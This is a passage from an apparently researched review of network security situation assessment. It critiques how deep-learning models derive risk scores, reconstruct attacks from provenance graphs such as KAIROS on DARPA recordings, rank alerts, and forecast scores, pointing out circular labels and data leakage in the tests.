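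In LSTM-DT, the deep network supplies an input to the formula, and researchers can check its detections against labelled attacks. In other papers, the deep network is trained to output the score itself. This training requires correct scores, but the public datasets only label records as attacks or normal traffic, and nobody has recorded how much danger the computer network was in.

In *A novel network security situation assessment model*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023) calculate the labels for their model, MSWOA-BiGRU. According to the abstract, the analytic hierarchy process derives "the actual situation values, which serve as labels". The network is a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, that reads the sequence in both directions. A search procedure modelled on how whales hunt chooses its settings, such as the learning rate.

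To make those labels, the researchers divided UNSW-NB15 into slices of one minute and calculated four indicators for each:

- Threat adds up the attacks on every host, multiplying each by the host's importance and by 10 to the power of the attack's severity level, then divides by the total number of attacks. One step in severity therefore counts tenfold, but twice as many attacks of the same mix leave the indicator unchanged.
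- Vulnerability adds up the severity scores of the known flaws on every host, again multiplied by the host's importance.
- Reliability combines a score for the network's layout with the number of open ports.
- Availability combines the change in traffic, the variety of addresses and protocols, and the share of events that are security incidents.

The label is the weighted sum

*SV* = *w*₁ × threat + *w*₂ × vulnerability + *w*₃ × reliability + *w*₄ × availability.

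The paper's comparison matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.023 and gives weights of about 0.39, 0.28, 0.165 and 0.165. If the four indicators are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after scaling to between 0 and 1, the label is about 0.62.

The network then receives the same indicators and learns to predict the label. Its mean squared error was 0.00152, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.04, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in the labels. Five other models had mean squared errors between 0.00268 and 0.00465. But the labels are the weighted sum of the indicators, so calculating that sum directly gives zero error and is faster than using the network. The network's low error shows that it has copied the formula well, but it isn't evidence that the formula measures danger.

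A more accurate neural network will reproduce any mistake in the formula more closely. The layout score may contain such a mistake. Zhang, Fu and colleagues write that a higher layout score means a less stable network and that machines with more branches are more exposed to attack. But their formula, as printed, assigns 0.1 to a machine with more than five branches and 1.0 to one with fewer than three, so a more exposed layout lowers the total and makes the network look safer.

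To check whether its labels make sense, the paper plots them beside the number of serious vulnerabilities. Several peaks coincide, at samples 1, 6, 13 and 17. Where the two curves diverge, the paper uses security incidents to explain the difference. For example, the label rose between samples 3 and 4 while serious vulnerabilities fell, which the paper attributes to a jump in incidents. Some agreement is inevitable because both quantities are already in the formula. With two quantities to choose from, one of them will also usually move in the same direction as the label.

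The paper's two reviewers also didn't ask what evidence connected the labels to the actual security of a network. PeerJ's *Review History*, which covers three versions of the paper, shows that one reviewer asked for details of how the weights were assigned. The other asked which indicator mattered most and whether another method of calculating the weights would work.

Training a network to imitate a formula can make sense when the formula's inputs are hard to collect. For instance, scanning every host for flaws takes time, and a network that could estimate the same score from traffic alone would save work. A network might also be less affected by corrupted data than the formula. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues added up to 10% noise to the dataset, the average error rose only from 0.00150 to 0.00187. They didn't run the formula on the same noisy data, so it is unknown whether the network has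 any advantage there.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers use newer networks but get their scores in much the same way. Liu and Yao, whose attack classifier appeared in the previous section, rate each type of attack with figures from CVSS 4.0, the current version of a standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. They then adjust the ratings for the place where the network runs. Confidentiality, integrity and availability get weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 in a smart home, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 in a smart city, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 on a smart farm. With *C*, *I* and *A* for the harm an attack does to each,

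impact = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*C*)(1 − *w*₂*I*)(1 − *w*₃*A*).

An attack with the highest value, 0.56, on all three has an impact of 0.72 in the home, 0.87 in the city and 0.63 on the farm.

Adjusting for the setting is reasonable, since a farm can often tolerate an outage that a city can't, but it means the same traffic can get different ratings. Liu and Yao drew 15 random groups of 25 to 50 flows from CICIDS2017, each standing for a minute of traffic. One group counted as "super risk" for the home and the city but only "high risk" for the farm. The paper reports that its scores are mostly close or identical to the "real" ones, again without defining the real ones separately from the formula. The scale isn't settled either. A predecessor's formula could give 1.56 on a scale that ended at 1, so Liu and Yao extended the top band, which starts at 0.81, to 10.

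*Network Security Situation Analysis and Forecasting System Based on Probability Neural Network* (Hong, Ying and colleagues, accepted December 2025) calculates a value for each host from its attacks, weights the hosts by importance and assigns the total to one of five levels. A neural network then learns to assign the levels and gets 96.78% of them right. The approach is the same as in MSWOA-BiGRU, but with levels instead of exact scores, and the accuracy again measures agreement with a formula. *Network security situation assessment method based on ACDAE-ResBiGRU* (Zhang, 2025) also calculates the score from the severity and impact of attacks, and supports it with classification measures and mean squared error.

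*End-to-End Network Security Prediction* (Ni, 2026) reports that its scores differ by 0.04 on average from a "real situation label or expert annotation score". Using expert scores would be an advance, but the paper doesn't identify any experts or explain how they scored the traffic. The paper also forecasts the score, using training labels based partly on the output of the earlier assessment model.

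None of the network scores above has been compared with confirmed incidents on a working network, financial losses or the independent judgment of named analysts. The nearest thing to outside evidence is in *Neuro-Bayesian-Symbolic Residual Attention Shallow Network*, where Popescu-Bodorin and Togher (2026) calibrated a risk-scoring network against expert judgment and used the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. However, their system appears to score software projects rather than the changing state of a network.

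The public datasets couldn't be used to compare scores with damage anyway. A traffic generator produced the attacks in UNSW-NB15, for example, so they caused no real losses. Researchers would need a working network with a good record of its incidents. They could ask several analysts to rank 100 past days from safest to most dangerous without seeing the scores, then check how closely their rankings match the scores. They could also check whether confirmed intrusions fall mostly on high-scoring days, and whether the score is a better guide to the days with intrusions than a count of alerts.

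### What one number hides

Even a well-validated formula would lose information by multiplying probability by impact. Suppose that on one day there is a 0.9 probability that someone is scanning a web server, with an impact of 0.2. On another day, there is a 0.2 probability that an intruder is in the customer database, with an impact of 0.9. Both days score 0.18, which is "safe" on the five-band scale, but the scan calls for little more than a firewall rule, while the possible intrusion should have an analyst checking the database at once.

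Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who worked on nuclear reactor safety, made this objection in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They call the definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and use the list to draw a curve showing the probability of at least a given amount of damage. The probability of damage of 0.5 or more is zero on the day of the scan and 0.2 on the day of the possible intrusion, so this one point on the curve distinguishes two days that have the same score. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk this way, as a probability distribution of outcomes.

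Kaplan and Garrick's list also includes some probability for scenarios nobody has thought of. LSTM-DT has no such category, because its decision tree classifies every record as either normal or one of nine known attacks. A new kind of attack is therefore assigned the impact of whichever of those classes it resembles.

Averaging hides more, because a single attack barely changes the score. The LSTM gives normal records an average attack probability of 0.345, so with an impact of 0.25, each contributes about 0.09. If one record in a window of 40 has an attack probability of 1 and the maximum impact of 1, the score rises from about 0.09 to about 0.11 and stays in the safe band. The strange login in the stolen-password example would be one record among many thousands. Liu and Yao avoid this dilution by leaving normal flows out of the average, but then a minute with one attack flow can score as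 high as a minute with fifty.

### When a score is useful

Such scores are also common outside cybersecurity. *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) gives three examples: the letter grades that American civil engineers give the country's infrastructure, the colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government has since dropped, and value-at-risk, the amount a portfolio could lose at a stated level of probability. MacKenzie argues that because these scores are so widely used, how to build them deserves careful study.

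Of the three, value-at-risk is the best model for a situation score because it can be shown to be wrong. If a bank says it will lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred, but it does so on ten, its estimate was wrong. A situation score of 0.5 can't be checked this way unless its designers tie it to something countable, such as the chance that analysts will confirm an intrusion within a week.

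Without such a link, a score can still show a trend. A manager who can't read 1,800 alerts can see that the score has climbed for three weeks and ask why. Even a formula with doubtful weights may be good enough for this, as long as the weights and the sensors stay the same. If the company installs a more sensitive detector, a larger share of events will count as security incidents, and the score may rise even though the network is no less safe than before.

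Comparing sites is harder because several of MSWOA-BiGRU's indicators, including open ports and known flaws, are sums over every host. A head office with 2,000 computers would tend to look worse than a branch with 50 simply because it is bigger. A fair comparison needs figures per host, one common scale and similar monitoring at both sites. A company deciding which branch to help first might learn as much from the number of unpatched servers at each as from the score.

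In reports to managers, it is safest to show a score together with the parts that make it up. If the report says "0.62, up from 0.45, mostly because of 40 alerts on the file server", the reader knows where to look and an analyst can check the explanation. To find out whether those alerts followed from a strange login on somebody's computer, the analyst needs software that tracks which event led to which.

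## How do graph models reconstruct an attack?

A provenance graph records which events on a computer may have led to others. Its nodes are running programs (processes), files and network connections. Each edge is one event between two nodes, with a time and a type such as "read" or "execute". The operating system's logging tools, such as Linux Audit, supply the events. When two alerts look unrelated, the graph can show whether a path connects them. Comprehension requires this kind of explanation, which a situation score does not provide.

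Normal work leaves regular patterns in the graph. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Nginx, a widely used web server, which receives a request, opens a page, reads it, sends it to the visitor and closes the file. An attack on the same server might leave the events below, which are made up but follow the outline of the web-server attack that Karunasingha and colleagues describe.

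| Time | Process | Event | Other node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Web server | receives from | Outside address A |
| 10:01 | Web server | writes | File "updater" |
| 10:02 | Web server | executes | File "updater" |
| 10:05 | Updater | receives from | Outside address B |
| 10:06 | Updater | writes | Library file |
| 10:09 | Login service | opens | Library file |

An analyst who notices the login service behaving oddly can trace events backwards from it. The service opened a library that the updater had written, and the web server had written and started the updater just after receiving data from address A. Tracing forwards from address A shows what else the intruder may have reached. The order of events matters because the updater could not have affected the login service through the library if the service had last opened it at 10:04, before the updater wrote to it.

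An edge shows only that one node could have influenced another. The web server may have received data from a thousand visitors by 10:01, and the graph doesn't show which of them sent the attack. The graph also links the attack to everything the server does afterwards. According to *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a single suspicious event can make millions of nodes suspect, a problem called dependency explosion. Reconstructing an attack therefore depends on choosing the few edges worth following.

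### KAIROS: from unexpected events to a summary

Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *KAIROS*, make that choice with a graph neural network. Their system, also called KAIROS, trains on normal activity only and learns to predict the type of each new event:

1. It turns the name of each node into 16 numbers, so that files in the same directory get similar numbers.
2. It keeps a memory of 100 numbers for each node. After every event, a GRU updates the memories of the two nodes involved.
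3. When a new event arrives, the graph neural network combines the memories of its two nodes with those of their neighbours, using a sample of up to 20.
4. The last layers give a probability to each of nine event types. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the type that actually occurred.

If KAIROS gives "read" a probability of 0.9 when the web server reads a page, the error is 0.11. If it gives "execute" a probability of only 0.01 when the server runs the updater, the error is 4.61. KAIROS predicts only what kind of event would occur between the two nodes, not how likely they were to interact.

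A single high error is poor evidence of an attack, because harmless software also does unusual things. KAIROS therefore looks for unusual events that share a node over time. It divides the record into 15-minute windows and, in each, selects the events whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's mean. KAIROS treats a node as suspicious if it is rare and takes part in such an event. It calculates rarity as ln(*N* ÷ (*n* + 1)), where *N* is the number of windows and *n* is the number in which the node appears. With 400 windows, a node that appears in 399 scores 0 and one that has never appeared scores 5.99.

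Windows that share a suspicious node then join the same queue, even if they are hours apart. If the updater is idle until the afternoon and then contacts address B again, the afternoon window can join the morning one. Each window's score is the average of its high errors, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. Three linked windows that score 3, 2 and 4 give a queue score of 24, which is higher than that of a single window that scores 10. KAIROS raises an alert when the queue's score exceeds a threshold set using normal data.

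A queue can still contain thousands of edges, so KAIROS merges repeated events and applies the Louvain algorithm, using each edge's error as its weight. The algorithm finds groups of nodes that are more strongly linked to one another than to the rest of the graph. Each group becomes a candidate summary graph. In the example, a good summary would contain the web server, the updater, the library and the login service, but none of the ordinary page requests.

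### Tests on the DARPA recordings

Most tests of such systems use recordings from Transparent Computing, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In exercises in 2018 and 2019, one team attacked web, email and login servers while generating harmless activity such as browsing and checking email. Another team recorded the activity on the machines. The datasets are named after the recording systems, such as CADETS (on computers running FreeBSD) and THEIA (on Linux). DARPA published the datasets with an account of the attacks.

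In the 2018 THEIA recording, the attacker broke in through the Firefox browser, installed a program with full administrator rights and used it to fetch two more. A few days later, the attacker injected code into a mail program and scanned the network from it. Only 3,119 of the 32.4 million events, or about 0.01%, belonged to the attack. KAIROS reduced the recording to a summary of 20 nodes and about 30 edges, which is short enough for an analyst or a language model to read and closely matches DARPA's account. The summary left out Firefox's connections to two of the attacker's addresses, because Firefox contacts outside addresses all the time. KAIROS may also have missed them because it labels any event between a process and a network connection as either "send" or "receive", so even a connection to a malicious address need not produce a large error. An attacker can also try to imitate normal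 patterns, which researchers call a mimicry attack.

Cheng and colleagues measured detection by time window. KAIROS flagged every window that contained part of an attack, so its recall was 100% on all seven DARPA datasets they used, with precision between 44% and 82%. Precision was lowest on the 2019 CADETS recording, where KAIROS flagged seven attack windows and nine others. The researchers then reclassified all nine as correct, raising precision to 100%. They argued that the web server was still compromised during those windows, although DARPA's account of the attack no longer mentions it. An analyst who has to clean the machine would probably agree, but the researchers made this change after seeing the results.

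Other false alarms came from new software. On an Android device, KAIROS flagged a screenshot tool that didn't appear in its training data. Retraining on the false alarms from one day removed both falsely flagged time windows on a later day. But if an intruder is active in the retraining data, the model may learn that activity as normal.

Precision by window is also a poor measure of an analyst's workload, since the median window in the THEIA test held 57,000 events. The summaries make the output readable, but one alert can have several candidates. Karunasingha and colleagues found no earlier work that determined which of them showed the attack.

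### Ranking alerts by the graphs around them

Karunasingha and colleagues developed a system that ranks alerts so that analysts can start with those most likely to be genuine. The alerts come from Captain, Wang and colleagues' rule-based detector. Captain marks a process as less trusted when it reads from an unknown address, does the same to the files that process writes, and raises an alert when an untrusted node takes part in a sensitive event.

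Older rule-based detectors apply the same settings to every program. Captain instead tunes its settings by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It learns a starting trust level for each node, the rate at which distrust spreads along each event, and the level of distrust that should trigger an alert. The login service often starts a command shell but Firefox almost never does, so this event should trigger an alert more easily when Firefox starts the shell. Wang and colleagues report that this tuning cut false alarms by more than 90% on average compared with older rule-based detectors.

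For each alert, an adapted version of KAIROS collects the activity up to that moment and splits it into candidate graphs. The ranking model describes each graph with simple statistics, including its size, time span, counts of processes and files, and KAIROS's errors. An autoencoder reconstructs these statistics, and a logistic function turns the reconstruction error into a probability *p* that the graph is malicious.

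An alert is genuine if at least one of its graphs shows an attack. The model therefore multiplies the chances that each graph is harmless and subtracts the result from one:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *p*ₖ)^*w*ₖ.

The weights *w* set how much each graph counts. If three graphs have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 and every weight is one, then *P* = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.81. The plain average would be only 0.37, because the two low probabilities would pull it down. But many graphs with low probabilities can also produce a high *P*. With weights of one, ten graphs with a probability of 0.2 each give 0.89, which is higher than the result for the alert with one clearly suspicious graph. Smaller weights reduce this effect, and with weights of one third, the first example gives 0.42. The rule also treats the graphs as independent evidence, although they all come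 from the same stretch of activity. Finally, the model moves *P* up or down by a limited amount, using Captain's own details about the alert.

Training this model is awkward because the labels only identify alerts that belong to an attack, and nobody has confirmed that the others are harmless. The model therefore trains on both confirmed attack alerts and unlabelled ones. In each round, it treats the unlabelled alerts that it currently ranks lowest as harmless, using as many of them as there are confirmed alerts. This avoids treating every unlabelled alert as harmless, but the model's early rankings influence what it learns later.

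### What the ranking achieved

The study trained the model on some days of the 2018 CADETS and THEIA recordings and tested it on another. Recall@5 is the share of confirmed attack alerts that the model places among the first five, and the mean rank is their average position in the list. The study compared the trained model with two simpler rankings that use KAIROS's errors directly, one by the score of the whole queue and the other by the score of the most anomalous summary graph.

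| Dataset | Activity used | Ranking | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Up to the alert | Queue score | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 17.6 |
| CADETS | Up to the alert | Highest graph score | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 18.0 |
| CADETS | Up to the alert | Trained model | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.714 | 13.6 |
| CADETS | 60 more minutes | Trained model | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 12.6 |
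| THEIA | Up to the alert | Queue score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 166.8 |
| THEIA | Up to the alert | Highest graph score | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 95.0 |
| THEIA | Up to the alert | Trained model | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 22.0 |
| THEIA | 40 more minutes | Trained model | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 8.5 |

The trained model did better than both simpler rankings, but the tests had few confirmed attack alerts, with seven in CADETS and four in THEIA. Its Recall@5 of 0.429 on CADETS means three alerts out of seven, compared with two for the queue score, and its 0.750 on THEIA means three out of four. The researchers had to drop a third dataset because Captain raised only two confirmed attack alerts on it.

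On THEIA, including 40 more minutes of activity improved the mean rank of the four attack alerts from 22.0 to 8.5, because one low-ranked alert moved up. Without the extra activity, three alerts were in the top five, so the fourth must have been somewhere between 76th and 82nd to produce a mean of 22.0. With it, all four were in the top 20, but Recall@5 fell to 0.500 because one of the original top three dropped out of the top ten. Waiting would therefore have helped a team with time to check 20 alerts, but would have made a team with time for only five miss one more attack alert.

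Karunasingha and colleagues call the version with later activity "projection", but it waits 40 or 60 minutes and adds the events that actually happened instead of forecasting them. This is a fair way to test how much a perfect forecast would help, and the results are mixed. They tried waits of 10 to 100 minutes, and longer ones didn't steadily improve the ranking. For the main comparison, they chose waits that matched the documented length of the attacks, which a security operations centre wouldn't know in advance.

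The THEIA test also leaves out every alert outside the documented attack period, because Captain had raised many false alarms there and reconstructing their graphs would have taken too long. A working security team would have those alerts in its list too, so the ranks would probably be worse. On CADETS, the model trained on days 7 to 12 and was tested on day 6, so it had already learned from later attacks.

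The paper's comparison doesn't quite establish its conclusion that graphs of causes substantially improve the ranking of alerts, because all the rankings use the graphs. Captain doesn't rank its alerts, and the study didn't include a model trained on Captain's details alone to measure how much the graphs add. The trained model also learned from confirmed attacks, while the two simpler rankings did not. The results do show that a few confirmed examples can make KAIROS's output more useful, at least on these recordings.

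### Do detectors need the graph?

A large re-evaluation gives reason to doubt that graph neural networks are necessary even for detection. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading provenance-based detectors, including KAIROS, in one framework with the same data preparation and labels. The experiments took 453 days of computation, according to the *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers concluded that none of the eight was ready for practical use, although the detectors' published results were close to perfect.

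One reason is that earlier studies marked far too many nodes as malicious. According to *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025), some studies marked every node within two steps of the attack, others everything in the same batch of events, and others everything downstream of the first malicious node. A detector could then earn credit for flagging harmless nodes near the attack. When Bilot and Pasquier checked the DARPA recordings by hand, they found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes in each, where earlier work had marked thousands.

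They also built a much simpler detector, Velox. It turns file paths, commands and addresses into numbers with word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. A small neural network then predicts the type of each event from the two nodes it connects. Like KAIROS, Velox treats a large prediction error as suspicious, but it doesn't use earlier events or neighbouring nodes.

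The main measure was attack detection precision, the area under a curve of precision against the share of attacks detected. It equals 1 when a detector can find every attack without a false alarm. By this measure, Velox matched or beat the more complex systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. On the 2018 CADETS recording, only Velox and Orthrus, a graph-based system from the same group, found all three attacks with high precision, and Velox needed far less time and memory.

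The provenance graph is still useful. Velox gets its events from one, and a list of suspicious nodes doesn't show how the intruder got from the web server to the login service. Orthrus detects suspicious nodes, then follows the graph from them to recover more of the attack. The graph may therefore be more valuable for explaining an attack than for detecting it.

Velox may also succeed because the data contains attacks that are easy to find from names and addresses alone. Bilot and Pasquier cite work showing that the DARPA recordings contain artificial background activity and unusually conspicuous attacks. According to *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026), the recordings also rarely label harmless but unusual events, such as software updates and maintenance. Researchers therefore can't measure how well a detector separates such events from attacks.

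The systems are also unstable. When the researchers trained each one several times with identical settings, the results differed significantly. Neural networks start from random weights, and nothing in their training shows what an attack looks like. Bilot and colleagues suggest that because the networks learn to predict events rather than detect attacks, only some runs happen to learn features that expose the attacks. Velox has this problem too. The comparison that favours it uses each system's best run, so a company that trained it once could get a worse detector. The single figures that Karunasingha and colleagues report for each setting may likewise not be typical of repeated runs.

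### Storage, memory and delay

Recording every event takes a lot of space. *Accelerating Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Research with PIDSMaker* (Bilot, 2026) reports that the 2018 CADETS recording fills 10 gigabytes in a database, while the 2019 one fills 276. The largest 2019 recording, from a Linux system, fills 710 gigabytes. These recordings cover short exercises. An organisation that wanted to trace an intrusion back over several months would have to store much more or delete events that might later matter.

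Memory use depends more on the software. PIDSMaker, the framework that grew out of the re-evaluation, needs at least 100 gigabytes for the smallest datasets and 500 for the largest, because it keeps most of the data in memory to speed up experiments. KAIROS processes events as a stream, and Cheng and colleagues ran it on a server with 64 gigabytes.

KAIROS took a median of 12 seconds to process a 15-minute window of the THEIA recording, and 229 seconds for the busiest window. If processing times add up, one such server could handle about 75 similar recordings at the median load, but only three if all were at their busiest. A company with thousands of computers would need many servers or a detector that needs less computation.

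The larger delay comes from waiting for the window to end, so KAIROS may not analyse an event until 15 minutes after it happens. That would have left time to respond to the THEIA attack, in which two successive steps were almost an hour apart. It would be too slow to stop an intruder who copied the customer records within ten minutes, and ranking the alerts with 40 more minutes of activity would take even longer. Captain processes each event as it arrives instead of waiting for a window to end, and it used less than 10% of the processor in Wang and colleagues' tests. A team could block a suspicious connection as soon as Captain raises an alert, then use the slower graph analysis to find out how the intruder got in.

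## What can these models forecast?

A reconstructed attack covers only what the intruder has already done, but defenders also want to know what comes next. Researchers use "prediction" both for models that forecast the next values of a situation score and for models that forecast the attacker's next step.

### Forecasting the situation score

A score forecaster learns from a sliding window. Suppose the daily scores are 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.48, and the window is three days long. The first training example pairs 0.30, 0.32 and 0.31 with the answer 0.33. The window then moves forward one day, so the next example pairs 0.32, 0.31 and 0.33 with 0.50. Researchers choose the length of the window and the horizon, which is how far ahead the model forecasts.

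Most papers use a recurrent network to read the window, often a GRU. The LSTM has separate gates for keeping old memory and storing new information, but the GRU uses a single gate, *z*ₜ, to balance the old memory *h*ₜ₋₁ against the new information *g*ₜ:

*h*ₜ = *z*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *g*ₜ,

so a gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old memory and takes in 10% of the new information. Some versions also read the window backwards, which is legitimate here because the whole window lies in the past.

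A temporal convolutional network slides filters along the time axis, and each filter uses only current and earlier values. Deeper layers leave wider gaps between the values they combine. With filters two values wide and gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, four layers cover 16 steps. A Transformer uses attention to weight the steps in the window by importance. Many systems mix these designs. For instance, *Prediction of Network Security Situation Based on Attention Mechanism* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses convolution to extract features, a GRU to follow them over time and attention to weight them.

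In *Intelligent Cybersecurity Situational Awareness Model Based on Deep Neural Network* (2020), Ma, You and colleagues trained a four-layer network and compared it with a support vector machine (an older learning method) and a grey model. They report that the deep network was the most accurate in simulated attacks.

A grey model can work with as few as four values. It replaces the scores with running totals, which smooths out fluctuations, fits an exponential curve to the totals and converts the result back into scores. If *x*ₖ is the score at step *k* and *m*ₖ is the average of the running totals at steps *k* − 1 and *k*, the model chooses *a* and *b* so that *x*ₖ + *a* × *m*ₖ = *b* fits the scores as closely as possible. Scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.242 and 0.266 have running totals of 0.20, 0.42, 0.662 and 0.928, and the forecast is about 0.29, which continues the growth of 10% a step. Because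 the curve can only rise or fall steadily, a grey model can't follow a score that jumps during an attack and then drops back, so other methods can easily outperform it on that kind of data.

Ni tested a system that feeds past scores and traffic features into a convolutional network with attention against stronger competitors. Averaged over five runs, the system's root mean square error was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for a Transformer, 0.17 for a convolutional network combined with an LSTM, and 0.20 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Ni used three public datasets but doesn't specify which of them produced these errors.

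### What does an error of 0.08 mean?

An error of 0.08 is less than half the width of one band on the five-band scale. Whether it is good depends on how much the score usually changes between periods. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. The table compares this rule with an imaginary trained model on the six-day series above.

| Day | Actual score | Repeat the last value | Trained model |
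|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The trained model has a root mean square error of 0.072, compared with 0.078 for simply repeating the last value, so training reduced the error very little. An error of 0.08 would be impressive on a series that swung by 0.3 every day. Both forecasts also missed the jump on day 5, the only day when a warning would have been useful.

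Neither Ni nor Hong and colleagues report how well repeating the last value would have done. Hong and colleagues compare their GRU with two other neural networks. They use the first 300 minutes of each of five days to forecast the next 60, with a root mean square error of at most 0.0603 and a mean absolute error of at most 0.0241. The gap between the two measures suggests that most forecasts were close and a few were far off. The model forecasts one to three periods at a time and then rolls forward, but they don't say whether it receives the actual scores before each new forecast. If it does, it is forecasting much less than an hour ahead, and repeating the last value would be hard to beat.

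A forecast is easier to judge when it predicts something countable. In *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, Gurjar and Camp (2026) forecast whether the number of alerts per minute will soon escalate. They borrow methods from finance and use the current number of alerts, its volatility and its recent momentum. They report about 91% accuracy, 89% recall and 98% precision. If all three figures describe the same test, about 70% of its cases were escalations, so always predicting an escalation would have been right about 70% of the time. The model does better than that, but the test is weak evidence of how it would perform where escalations are rare.

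### When the future leaks into the test

Some of the lowest errors come from models that split the series into simpler parts before forecasting. *Network Security Situation Prediction Model Based on EMD and ELPSO Optimized BiGRU* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses empirical mode decomposition (EMD). This method draws one smooth curve through the peaks of the series and another through the troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves from the series. Repeating this isolates the fastest fluctuations. Those are removed, and the same procedure is applied to the remainder to find slower ones. The paper's series yielded five components and a long-term trend. A GRU that reads in both directions forecasts each part, and the model adds these forecasts to predict the score.

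The scores came from 120 weekly bulletins in which China's national internet emergency centre counts infected computers, tampered websites and similar problems. The researchers trained on the first 101 weeks and tested on the last 18, forecasting one week ahead. Decomposition cut the mean absolute error from 0.0082 to 0.0032.

Such an improvement is meaningful only if the researchers set the test weeks aside before decomposing the series. Otherwise, the components for earlier weeks contain information about later ones. Suppose a simpler decomposition defines each week's "trend" as the average of that week and its two neighbours, and the scores for three consecutive weeks are 0.34, 0.32 and 0.60. The trend in the middle week is (0.34 + 0.32 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.42. A model that receives this trend and the first two scores can calculate the third exactly, as 3 × 0.42 − 0.34 − 0.32 = 0.60. In real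 use, nobody could calculate that trend until the third week was over.

EMD has the same problem because a week counts as a peak only if the following week is lower. Forecasters in other fields have known about this problem for years. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) lists many studies that decomposed the whole series first and cites evidence that each new data point significantly changes the components. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that components from a related wavelet method depend on later values, which inflates the reported accuracy.

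Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe decomposing the situation series but don't mention removing the test weeks first, so information from later weeks may have leaked into the forecasts. Their weekly results are also consistent with a leak, which would help least at the end of the series, where there are no later weeks to draw on. The average error was about 0.0015 over the first 17 test weeks but 0.038 in the last, although the text gives every error as below 0.004. The same network without decomposition had an error of only 0.018 in that last week. One bad week can't prove a leak, especially as EMD's curves are least reliable at the ends of a series, but the reported gain from decomposition isn't safe evidence of better forecasting.

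The remedy is to decompose only the data available when each forecast is made. *VMDNet* (2025), which forecasts electricity demand, decomposes each input window separately. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) decomposes the data in a window that moves forward with the forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that the rule of scaling with the training data alone also applies to forecasts, and Ni follows this rule.

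The same check would be worthwhile for a temporal convolutional model that Hong and colleagues cite. Its developers removed noise from the scores with another decomposition method, and its forecasts then accounted for 99.9% of the variation. Such a close fit may mean that the series was very smooth, or that the model had been given some information about the values it was forecasting.

### Does the order of the data mean anything?

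Even a test without leaks can only show that a model has learned the patterns in its data. In CICIDS2017, those patterns include the schedule of the researchers' attacks. The researchers guessed passwords on Tuesday, flooded servers on Wednesday and broke into a machine on Thursday. They ran port scans on Friday, although real intruders often run them before breaking in. A model trained on this sequence may forecast the rest of the experiment well without learning how attackers behave.

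NSL-KDD, another of Ni's datasets, is even less suitable. It is a version of a 1999 dataset with the duplicate records removed, and its records have no timestamps, so consecutive rows don't form the history of a network. Ni also resampled the data, including the test sets, to balance the types of traffic, which changes how a score built from the data rises and falls.

*Unravelling the Sequential Patterns of Cyber Attacks* (ElSalamony, Barakat and Mostafa, 2025) looks for recurring sequences of attacks in the UNSW-NB15 dataset and reports that statistical tests and experts confirmed its findings. But a traffic generator produced those attacks, so the sequences may reflect its schedule. A statistical test can show that one type of attack tends to follow another in the dataset, but not that real attackers work in that order.

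The weekly bulletins from China do have a chronological order, but they report national totals, so even a perfect forecast would not show whether a particular company was about to be attacked.

### Forecasting the attacker's next step

Shen, Mariconti and colleagues (2018) built Tiresias, a system that forecasts the next security event on a computer. Their data came from Symantec's intrusion prevention product and covered 3.4 billion events of 4,495 types, from about 740,000 machines a day over 27 days. Tiresias is an LSTM with four memory cells working in parallel. It uses a machine's events so far to assign a probability to each event type, then predicts the most likely one. The researchers tested it on machines not included in its training data.

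Over five test days, Tiresias predicted the exact next event 81% to 83% of the time. A model that used only the last two events was correct 54% to 67% of the time, and a Markov chain, which uses only the last event, was correct 52% to 62% of the time. This test is fairer than those of the score forecasters because the Markov chain covers the equivalent of repeating the last value. It predicts a repeat when an event is most often followed by itself.

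Models trained in November 2017 were still right about 92% of the time in late February 2018, a higher rate than at the start. The rise came after one of the three most common alerts became about ten times rarer in December, probably because companies had installed software updates.

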